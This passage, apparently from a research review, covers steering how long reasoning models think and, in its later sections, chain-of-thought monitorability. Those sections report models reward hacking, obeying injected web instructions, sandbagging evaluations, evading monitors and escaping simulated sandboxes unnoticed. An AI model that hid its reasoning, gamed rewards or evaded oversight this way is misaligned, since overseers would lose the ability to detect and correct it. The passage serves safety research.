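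They extracted a commitment direction by subtracting the average hidden state at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. For a confidence direction, they inserted a request after each proposal for the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. Two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude.

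The researchers then steered the model with each direction at a single token, towards and away from confidence or commitment. The table shows the difference between steering towards and steering away, for the probability that the next word signals backtracking, such as "Wait" or "But", and for the model's confidence rating.

| Model | Backtracking probability: confidence / commitment direction | Confidence rating: confidence / commitment direction |
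|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 / 0.56 | 4.7 / 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.65 / 0.64 | 4.3 / 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 / 0.81 | 6.1 / 0.6 |

Both directions control backtracking about equally well, but only the confidence direction has a large effect on the rating. When the researchers kept steering from an earlier proposal onwards, steering towards more confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, and steering towards less confidence lengthened it by 2,511. Steering with the commitment direction had comparable effects on length, so at least two separate directions can change how long a model reasons.

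The two directions also differ under the logit lens. In Olmo, the confidence direction decodes to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while the commitment direction decodes to the start of the end-of-thinking token at one end and words such as "But" at the other. The angle between them may be near 90 degrees partly because Cheng and colleagues took the confidence direction from the end of the added sentence and the commitment direction from the end of the model's own. That would not explain why the two directions affect the rating so differently.

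A direction that predicts a problem's difficulty does not necessarily control how long the model reasons. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, trained a probe to predict the difficulty of programming problems from the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, after removing whatever could be predicted from the length of the response. When they steered the model along the probe's direction at nine strengths, average reasoning length stayed between about 38,000 and 40,000 tokens, and random directions changed it just as much.

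Sheng and colleagues' difficulty vector, which still included length, had cut the same model's reasoning on science questions from about 7,000 tokens to 1,000. Together, the two results suggest that difficulty alone doesn't change the length. However, they aren't directly comparable, because Gjølbye and colleagues steered one layer rather than all of them and used a probe's weights, which can predict a property well without pointing in a direction that the model uses.

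### Knowing the answer and being ready to stop

A model can have the answer long before it stops reasoning. *SyncThink* (2026) cut reasoning off at different points and made the model answer. Accuracy levelled off after about 60 percent of the reasoning, but the end-of-thinking token still ranked around 1,000th among the possible next tokens. *ROM* (2026) found that a probe on Qwen3-8B could distinguish the last useful tokens of a response from the first redundant ones with 86 percent accuracy. A classifier given only the tokens' positions did no better than chance, so the probe isn't just detecting how far along the response is.

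A forum post, *The termination circuit: how reasoning models stop thinking*, traced the decision to stop in Qwen3-1.7B. One feed-forward network, in layer 27 of 28, supplied about 40 percent of the end-of-thinking token's score, and eight components together supplied 71 percent. The score stayed low through most of the reasoning, even after the model could have answered correctly, and jumped when the model wrote out its final answer.

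The post's main experiment copied that final sentence into the middle of the reasoning, at a point where the model could already answer correctly. The end-of-thinking token became the most likely next token in 94 percent of cases. The figure was 8 percent when the sentence contained a different number, and 16 percent when it contained the right number but was placed before the model could have worked it out. The model seems to stop when it has stated an answer that matches one it has already computed.

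Activation patching gave a similar result. Copying the full hidden state from the real stopping point to an earlier point transferred the decision to stop about 99 percent of the time, but the best single direction recovered only about 20 percent of that effect. At least in this model, readiness to stop is a pattern across many dimensions that appears suddenly rather than building up along one direction.

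This seems to conflict with the experiments in which a single direction shortened the reasoning. Both findings can be true if most steering acts indirectly, for example by making the model more confident, so that it rechecks its work less and reaches an answer sooner. The late layers would then respond to that answer as usual. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers towards the states in which reasoning ends, which also shortens the reasoning smoothly, but only within a limited range of steering strengths.

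The indirect route would also explain why the middle layers looked most important in ThinkEdit while the stopping decision appears in the last few. The middle layers would influence what the model writes next, such as another check or a conclusion, and the late layers would determine whether it stops there. The model then wouldn't need to store a target length anywhere. A probe could still predict the length from the question, because the question affects how many checks and detours the model is likely to make.

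## What happens to the answers when the length is steered?

Cutting a model's reasoning in half is useful only if its answers stay right. A reasoning model sometimes keeps checking an answer that was already correct, and removing those checks saves time without harming the answer. But other checks catch real mistakes, and the token count alone doesn't show which kind was removed. Longer reasoning is just as ambiguous, since the added tokens may be new work or the same step repeated.

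### How far steering works before the model loops

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The researchers had it solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, with a marker before the final answer. They recorded the hidden state just before each step label and just before the answer marker. States from different steps lie in different regions, which a linear probe can tell apart, and the states before the answer marker occupy their own region. As the model works through a problem, its states move towards that region.

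To get the steering direction, the researchers subtracted the states before the steps of a solution from the state before its answer marker, then averaged the differences. Adding the whole average difference (α = 1) would move a state by the average distance between the middle of a solution and its end. Adding part of it shortens the reasoning, and subtracting part lengthens it.

Accuracy changed by only about 1 percent up to a steering strength of 0.4, and length responded fairly steadily up to 0.8. Beyond 0.8, the model fell into loops and repeated its steps, so the added length was no longer a sign of more reasoning. The loop ratio, apparently the share of responses that contain such repetition, stayed below 1 percent up to a strength of 0.5.

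The paper is unclear about where in each response the steering was applied. Its appendix gives the position just before the answer marker, but by then no reasoning is left to shorten. A separate compute estimate counts steering at every token, which fits the results better.

Longer reasoning also brought little benefit. Prolonging every GSM8K solution raised accuracy by about 0.4 points, and steering along the same direction raised it from 36.4 to 38.2 percent on MATH500. *ChainSearch* (2026) steered a model along directions associated with correct reasoning, which changed the length of its responses but didn't consistently improve the answers. Steering at more points mainly increased the number of problems on which the answers got worse.

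### A direction that predicts difficulty but doesn't control length

Gjølbye and colleagues, whose difficulty direction had no visible effect on reasoning length, rated each programming problem by how often 32 models solved it. At several layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and at ten points in its reasoning, they trained a ridge probe, a linear probe that penalises large weights, after removing the influence of response length. They kept the probe that predicted difficulty best. The direction is

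d = (w/s) / ‖w/s‖

Here w contains the probe's weights, and s contains the standard deviation of each number in the hidden state. Dividing w by s converts the weights back to the model's own scale.

They added ασd to the hidden state at every reasoning token, where σ is the standard deviation of the problems along d. With α = 3, the state moves three standard deviations towards "hard". They repeated the test with a random direction and with one perpendicular to d. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

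| Strength α | Difficulty direction | Random direction | Direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 39,490 | 40,248 | 38,197 |
| 0 | 39,279 | 40,531 | 38,894 |
| 3 | 39,942 | 40,188 | 39,632 |

The middle row has no steering at all, yet its three averages differ by about 1,600 tokens, so chance could explain the other differences.

A probe can read a property that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first rises with difficulty because hard problems have longer statements, but the later layers use only the second to compute whether to continue. A probe could predict difficulty from the first number, but changing that number would not affect whether the model continues.

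The probe's weights can also be the wrong direction to steer in. Suppose the state consists of two numbers that contain the same random noise, and only the first also rises with difficulty. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But harder problems move the state along (1, 0). Steering along the weights would also lower the second number, which doesn't depend on difficulty.

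This result rules out only one direction, at the strengths tested. Removing length first may also have removed the part of the difficulty signal that affects length. And three standard deviations along a single direction may be a small change to the whole hidden state.

They also erased all the difficulty information that a linear probe could read from the recorded states, and the relation between difficulty and the shape of the path stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, on the programming problems, the erasure removed only three of 3,584 dimensions, which would hardly change the shape of any path.

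### Steering by editing a description

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) built a steering direction by editing text. It used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B. One model describes a hidden state in English, and the other rebuilds the state from that description.

The direction comes from one correct solution to a competition problem, in which 35 paragraphs begin with a word of doubt such as "Wait" or "But". Just before each of these paragraphs, the first model described the hidden state, ending with a prediction of the text to come. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed one, in which the derivation simply continues with a sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The second model then rebuilt a state from each version:

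δ = state rebuilt from the edited description − state rebuilt from the original

Vitenko rescaled the 35 differences to the same length and averaged them to get the direction N. When the model solves a new problem, the program adds N at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. At full strength, the added vector is as long as the hidden state.

For comparison, Vitenko built a difference-of-means direction, D, from 297 correct solutions by subtracting the average state before a "Wait" paragraph from the average state before an ordinary paragraph. The table also includes results from prompting the model to solve the problem concisely. The easy questions are 997 GSM8K problems that the model had solved in all four attempts. Savings are percentages of all generated tokens, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

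| Method | Easy GSM8K: tokens saved | Easy GSM8K: accuracy change | MATH500: tokens saved | MATH500: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited descriptions (N) | 42.9 | −0.78 | 31.3 | −3.05 |
| Difference of means (D) | 26.8 | −0.30 | 20.1 | −1.45 |
| Request to be concise | 37.0 | −0.55 | 23.9 | −1.75 |

Random vectors of the same size as N did not shorten the responses and usually lengthened them. N saved the most tokens but also lost the most accuracy. On MATH500, it saved about 10 percent of the tokens for each point of accuracy lost, while D and the prompt saved about 14 percent. Vitenko tuned the strength of N and D separately, so part of the difference may come from how strongly each was applied.

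N seems to do more than suppress doubt. In a smaller test on 150 questions, each direction removed about 90 percent of the doubting paragraphs, but N cut the median reasoning length by 55 percent and D by 27 percent. The test was too small to compare their effects on accuracy.

It is less clear that the descriptions matter. The autoencoder recovered about 63 percent of the variation in hidden states from web and chat text, but only 30 percent in those from reasoning. Vitenko didn't test whether the second model would produce a similar direction from hand-written sentences instead of descriptions of real hidden states.

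### Training a model on its own shortened reasoning

A steered model needs the extra vector every time it runs. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S³-CoT*, used steering only to produce training examples. They gave each model the same questions twice, once asking for long reasoning and once for short, and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They then used this average to steer 5 to 15 layers at strengths of up to 0.5, which produced solutions of different lengths to GSM8K training problems. Stronger steering made the output collapse into repetition.

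They filtered the solutions in two ways. One filter keeps solutions with the correct answer. The other needs no answer key and keeps a question only if the model gives the same answer at every length. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the second filter kept 5,655 of 6,838 samples, and 99.9 percent of those were correct. For Llama 3 8B, it kept only 517. Requiring agreement probably favours easy questions, so a model trained on the remaining samples may learn little about shortening its reasoning on hard ones.

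Training began with solutions at least 90 percent as long as the originals and gradually added shorter ones. When the researchers trained only on the shortest solutions, the models used fewer tokens but lost substantial accuracy. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests, with the average token count in brackets. The last column gives the results of training on solutions with correct answers.

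| Model | Ordinary prompt | Request to be concise | S³-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3 (673) | 52.9 (431) | 55.4 (522) |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5 (755) | 34.8 (544) | 40.0 (564) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 81.9 (6,564) | 76.5 (5,251) | 81.3 (5,487) |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 92.6 (9,762) | 89.8 (8,095) | 91.0 (7,899) |

Training shortened the responses by 16 to 25 percent. The two general models gained accuracy and the two reasoning models lost some. These changes in accuracy can depend on very few answers. Nearly all of Qwen2.5's gain comes from AIME 2024, where it got four more of 90 answers right. Qwen3-4B got five fewer right on the same test.

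Some of the text that training removed was clearly repetition. In one example, the R1-distilled model had to work out how many customers a shop had on the third day, given 100 on the first, 50 more on the second and 500 in total. Before training, it went back over its reasoning eight times. After training, it checked the sum briefly and answered 250.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for brevity saved more tokens. One model trained this way, LASER-DE, averaged 2,880 tokens on the four tests, and its 80.9 percent accuracy was almost the same as that of S³-CoT's R1-distilled model. Du and colleagues suspect that LASER-DE's training data overlapped with the tests. It still used fewer tokens on medical questions, where overlap is less likely, but its advantage was smaller.

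Vitenko found that the token savings depended on training with steered examples. Qwen3-8B used 33.2 percent fewer tokens after training on its shortest correct steered solutions, though its score fell by 0.85 points. Training on its shortest correct ordinary solutions reduced token use by only 0.2 percent.

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, trained the steering into the weights more directly. Their direction separates the hidden states before and after R1-Distill-Qwen-7B becomes confident of the correct answer. Steering along it during generation shortened responses by 31 percent but lowered accuracy from 72 to about 56 percent. They then trained the lower layers on 24 problems to reproduce the steered states, with the steering at full strength from the point where the model could first answer correctly. The trained model wrote about 24 percent less reasoning on five tests,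 and its accuracy stayed within about two points of the original. The same training with a random direction did not shorten the reasoning, so the reduction depends on this particular direction. The loss of accuracy seems to depend largely on when the steering takes effect.

### Forcing, prompting and training for a budget

A program can control the length of a model's reasoning without editing the hidden states. In budget forcing, the program either ends the reasoning at a token limit and makes the model answer, or replaces the end-of-thinking token with "Wait" so that the model continues.

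In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tried both on Qwen3.5-4B. When limited to about 4,000 tokens, the model nearly always ran out before answering. Forcing an answer at that point raised accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 8.9 points on AIME problems. Some of the GPQA gain may be luck, since a guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Even so, the model had often done enough reasoning to answer a science question, though it had done enough to solve a competition problem much less often.

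Adding "Wait" to prolong a model's reasoning mostly fails to improve accuracy. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that adding it in R1-distilled models raised the average length from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy steadily fell. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found losses of 1.1 to 2.5 points in models whose reasoning was otherwise intact, with one larger loss of 9.3. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, adding "Wait, let me double check" to every GSM8K solution lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 30.5 points. The loss was only 0.7 points when the phrase was added just to the 12 percent of solutions that a probe had flagged as likely to be wrong. Steering prolonged this model's reasoning with less harm than inserting a phrase.

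Prompts are harder to rank because their effects vary. In the S³-CoT tests, the R1-distilled model lost more than five points of accuracy when asked to be concise. On the full GSM8K test, though, the same kind of request cut Qwen3-1.7B's token use by 34.9 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, while steering with N cut token use by 45.8 percent and accuracy by 0.82 points. On the 322 questions outside the easy set, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Stating a token budget in the prompt had little effect in Zavidnyi and colleagues' tests, because models not trained on such instructions largely ignored it.

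Vitenko also compared N with three published methods on 400 MATH problems. SEAL steers with the difference between paragraphs that carry out a solution and paragraphs that reflect on it. DEER asks for a trial answer at each "Wait" and stops if the model is confident enough. A word ban, based on *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), blocks the words that introduce doubt.

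| Method | Tokens saved, percent | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|
| N, full strength | 32.2 | −3.12 |
| N, half strength | 29.8 | −1.62 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6 | −1.75 |
| Word ban at paragraph starts | 24.8 | −2.62 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5 | −5.06 |
| DEER | 37.6 | −2.94 |

Halving the strength of N kept most of the saving and halved the loss. DEER saved the most, for about the same loss as N at full strength. Banning words does not always stop the model from checking its work. In one example, when the words were banned at the start of paragraphs, the model went on checking in Chinese.

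Training under a fixed token limit changes the model more deeply. Zavidnyi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and gave no reward to responses that reached the limit without an answer. On AIME, the trained Qwen3.5-4B beat the original by 34.8 points at that limit, but scored 30.2 points lower when both models could use about 64,000 tokens. After training, it wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, down from 27,300.

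The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding "Wait" up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per response, but its AIME accuracy at the larger limit didn't change, so the training had done more than teach it to stop early. On other tasks, the same kind of training shortened responses considerably with little loss of accuracy. A version trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens cut its average length on programming problems from 38,300 to 8,300 tokens and scored only one point below the original when both had a high token limit.

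### Which savings cost correct answers

Steering reduces accuracy mostly on hard problems. MATH500 has five difficulty levels, and Vitenko's direction N changed accuracy by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points from the easiest level to the hardest. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 7.0 points in Qwen3 models of four sizes, the largest with 235 billion parameters, so greater size didn't reliably prevent the loss.

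Vitenko also measured the effect of individual checks. In 1,000 unsteered responses, the program made the model answer before and after each stretch of doubt. The answer was right both times in 41 percent of cases and went from wrong to right in only 1.8 percent. Most of the others stayed wrong. Useful checks are rare, but a long response contains many stretches of doubt, and one successful check can decide the answer.

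A probe predicted fairly well where a useful check was about to start, scoring 0.84, where guessing would score 0.5. But switching off the steering at those points preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random points. A direction built only from redundant checks was almost identical to one built from useful checks, so N can't remove one kind and leave the other.

Another experiment measured how much reasoning helps after the model seems to have its answer. On 387 questions, Vitenko asked Qwen3-1.7B for its answer at every paragraph break and treated the answer as settled when four in a row agreed. The model then continued from the same text in different ways.

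| After the answer settles | Accuracy, percent | Further reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5 | 0 |
| End the reasoning and write an answer | 49.4 | 0 |
| Continue normally | 53.2 | 2,388 |
| Continue with N | 53.0 | 588 |
| Continue with D | 54.5 | 1,468 |

Ending the reasoning at this point lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, so some of the later text was still correcting mistakes. Steering with N removed three-quarters of that text and hardly changed accuracy, though the margin of error is about three points either way. Much of the later reasoning therefore looks like repetition the model doesn't need.

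Jayabahu and Adeleke seem to find the opposite. In their tests, reasoning past the best stopping point turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21.0 percent of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5.1 percent. They used a different model and different problems from Vitenko, and they determined when the model had reached the answer by checking against the correct one. Vitenko's rule relied only on the model repeating the same answer, which may be wrong. In ordinary use the correct answer is not available to check against, so most of the accuracy gain from a perfectly timed stop is unattainable.

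## What does unwritten reasoning do to human oversight?

Shorter reasoning saves tokens but leaves less text for anyone checking on the model. Developers now commonly use a second language model as a monitor to read the first model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only a model's actions, and longer chains are typically easier to monitor. Cutting repetition probably does little harm to monitoring. But when a model does useful steps in its hidden states instead of in text, the monitor can't read those steps.

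### Why written reasoning helps

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring a model's chain of thought (CoT) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They give two reasons why a CoT might reveal what a model is doing.

The first is necessity. When a task has more serial steps than one pass allows, as the thousand cup shuffles do, the model has to write some of them down. The authors expect that many of the most dangerous things a model could do, such as copying itself to another computer unnoticed, would also require written steps because they take long planning.

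The second is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is a weaker safeguard, because a change in training could remove the habit, and a model that detects that its reasoning is being read might override it.

Written reasoning has already helped monitors detect problems. Models that exploited flaws in their reward have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and models that followed instructions planted on a website have written that they were transferring money because the website instructed them to. Researchers have also used this reasoning to find broken tests and to detect when a model had identified its task as a test.

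A reasoning model's text can be this candid because reinforcement learning usually rewards the final result and doesn't score the reasoning directly. Training therefore puts much more pressure on the answers than on the reasoning to look harmless, so the reasoning can contain intentions that the answers would not show.

The necessity argument implies only that some reasoning appears in the text. The written part could look innocent while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. A model could also use words with private meanings, although pretraining on human writing makes this unlikely by default. Some harmful acts require very little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks.

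Korbak and colleagues call this monitorability fragile. More reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from readable English. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it less honest. Indirect pressure could do the same, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. They also worry about new architectures, citing Coconut and Huginn as research towards models that might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Such models would lose the safety advantage of a chain of thought.

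They want researchers to measure how much each architecture reduces monitorability and to find out whether hybrids of text and latent reasoning preserve some of it, but they don't ask developers to rule out latent designs. With HybridAgent, a monitor could judge mathematics answers from the visible text about as well as with a text-only model. Zou and colleagues didn't test whether the monitor could spot an intention to misbehave, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

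### Reading the silent part of an ordinary model

An ordinary transformer also reasons without writing. A small example is the forward pass in which the model interprets "bank" as a river bank in the example of Fred's fishing trip. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a much broader kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to look for hidden concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose.

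The logit lens treats every layer as if it encoded information in the same way. To correct for the differences, the researchers measured how a small change to a hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final hidden state at that position and at every later position t′. They averaged these effects over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The result is one matrix per layer. The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix before applying the output matrix W_U:

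lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's normalisation step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the output layer treats the first as support for "river" and the second as support for "money". A middle layer produces (0.2, 0.9), but the later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens would give "money". The Jacobian lens applies the swap first, which produces (0.9, 0.2), and so gives "river".

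A concept can affect the output in ways specific to one text. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general tendency, so the top words are ones that the hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the region these words describe. A vocabulary has more words than a hidden state has numbers, so a mix of enough word directions could reproduce any state. They therefore count a state as part of the J-space only if it is a sum of a few word directions with positive weights.

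When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the numbers. Meanwhile, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". It also showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked the model's progress and appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that much of a model's complex internal reasoning passes through representations that people can translate into words.

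In safety tests, the lens also showed "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in the J-space when the model's output didn't mention them. In some tests it showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. In two models that had learned to misbehave, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in one trained to score well with flawed reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code.

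A list of words still conveys much less than a readable argument. The word "trick" might come from the model's own plan or from its suspicion of someone else's, and a monitor would have to determine which. The lens mostly covers concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is largely noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers also knew what the two misbehaving models had learned, so they could recognise the revealing words.

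The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which specialised parts of the brain share a small amount of information through a common hub. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan to go shopping, which a person can describe, with the posture corrections their brain makes unnoticed. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), is based on exchanges with Jack Lindsey during the project. It reports several close similarities to the human workspace, discusses their limits and proposes further tests.

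### What makes silent reasoning stronger

The necessity argument gives overseers less assurance when a model needs to write less of its reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) examined how this need changes from pretraining to the later stages of training. It used two indirect measures, no-CoT capability (how well a model performs without written reasoning) and CoT controllability (how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning).

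The two measures correspond roughly to Korbak and colleagues' two reasons. If no-CoT capability rises, fewer tasks require written reasoning. If controllability rises, a model can more easily depart from its tendency to write down what it is thinking, so a monitor can rely less on the text, even on tasks where the model still needs to write out its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a CoT. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about real text:

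perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave 0.5 to one token and 0.125 to another, its perplexity on the two is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity.

Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls its measures of no-CoT reasoning and controllability imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their CoT.

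Both measures show how much reasoning a model could do without writing it out, not how much it leaves unwritten by default. A model with high no-CoT capability may keep producing honest, detailed reasoning, just as a student who can multiply 43 by 34 in their head may still write out the steps.

Findings on how well models can control their reasoning became less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that models did this surprisingly badly, which it considered good news because such models might also be bad at hiding things from a monitor. Controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with longer thinking and with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining). By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning, a major part of post-training, can increase controllability. Both results may be right if the effect depends on what the training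 rewards, but developers can no longer assume that more post-training will keep models' written reasoning candid.

The perplexity result matters most for the debate about architecture. A company can choose not to build a looped model or one with continuous thoughts, but it can hardly choose to make its models worse at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a forum post by draganover, collects further evidence that perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with how capable the finished models are without a CoT. If the relationship holds, part of the loss of monitorability comes with ordinary progress and would continue even if nobody adopted latent reasoning.

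Lower perplexity may not be the cause, though. Models with lower perplexity often also have more parameters, more layers and better data, and any of these could help them reason silently. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare models that reached the same perplexity in different ways.

OpenAI has a lot at stake because it treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It says monitoring can use actions and activations as well as text, but that so far it has also relied on the chain of thought.

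### The tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, the institute warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

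The clearest change was in mathematics. AISI gave models problems to solve without writing any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems rated above about 6 minutes.

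These times are estimates of difficulty, and they don't translate directly into serial steps. A student may spend half an hour searching for an idea that a model finds immediately. Contamination could also inflate the result, because competition problems circulate widely with their solutions, and a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to reason. A fair estimate needs problems written after the training cutoff, or at least variants with new numbers and structure.

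Even with a generous allowance for such effects, the jump is hard to dismiss, because half the reported figure for Astra would still be more than three times the previous best. Astra still writes a CoT, yet its silent reasoning is the strongest anyone has measured. It far exceeds anything in the published work on continuous thoughts, where models of a billion parameters gain a few points on school arithmetic.

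The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without such instructions.

In a third experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. The monitor saw only their actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. The figure was below 15 percent for previously tested models. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute has not named, reached 32 percent.

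The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the total. Across all runs, it got out unnoticed in about 16 percent. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex actions. So the result doesn't measure the risk from the released product, but it does show how much an overseer could lose if the reasoning stopped being informative and only the actions were left to watch.

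AISI still considers monitoring useful but, according to 凤凰网科技, sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) links the issue to recent incidents, including one in AISI's own testing, in which AI agents did not behave as intended. When developers can't guarantee that a model is aligned, they need to see what it is doing and be able to reconstruct what it did.

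### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument about latent reasoning turned to a specific model at the start of September 2026, when The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with an expletive. Both had co-authored the 2025 position paper with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who now had to answer them.

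Pachocki's defence was that Astra's computation has limited depth, at most twice GPT-4's. In the cup-shuffling example, a model that can handle five shuffles per pass has to write down at least 200 arrangements to follow a thousand shuffles. With twice the depth, it might handle ten per pass. A monitor would then see fewer intermediate results, but the model would still have to write down at least 100.

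The critics have a reply that doesn't depend on the numbers. Hashim explains that some see any deliberate step that weakens monitorability as a point of no return. They want a norm that no company trades monitorability for performance, which is easier to defend when models use no loops than when they use two. Looping is commercially attractive, so the same reasoning that justifies two passes this year could justify four next year. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that Pachocki himself has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

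OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on September 3, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's own tests. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade monitoring on certain sabotage tasks.

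The company found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning, as the necessity argument implies. It also stresses that the model was instructed to perform these evasions, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

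If the system that raised the flags in that last comparison reads the CoT, a model that writes fewer incriminating things could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. This probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because serious misbehaviour on a coding task usually leaves traces in the actions as well. But a low count of detected misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is less monitorable.

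None of this shows that looping caused the decline. Astra differs from Sol in many ways, and OpenAI mentions changes ranging from the pretraining data mix to the grading in reinforcement learning. Its later study suggests that better pretraining alone would raise no-CoT capability, and reinforcement learning can raise controllability, which looping has no obvious reason to affect. Olszowiec and colleagues also found little sign, in smaller looped models, that a second pass does a separate step of reasoning.

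Looping can't be ruled out as a cause either. The November study lists some architectural changes that improve silent reasoning, and a twofold difference in depth could matter a great deal for a model that uses its depth well. GPT-4 is also a poor baseline because it dates from 2023, its depth is not public, and the comparison doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced. Comparing two versions of the same model at equal perplexity, one with the loop and one without, would settle the question.

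Astra's abilities make the question more pressing. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that models were unlikely to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, and that by the time they could, they would probably rely on extended reasoning. Astra has since become the first model that OpenAI rates Critical for cyber capability, and it reached that level while its reasoning was becoming less informative. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

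### Telling people what a design does to monitorability

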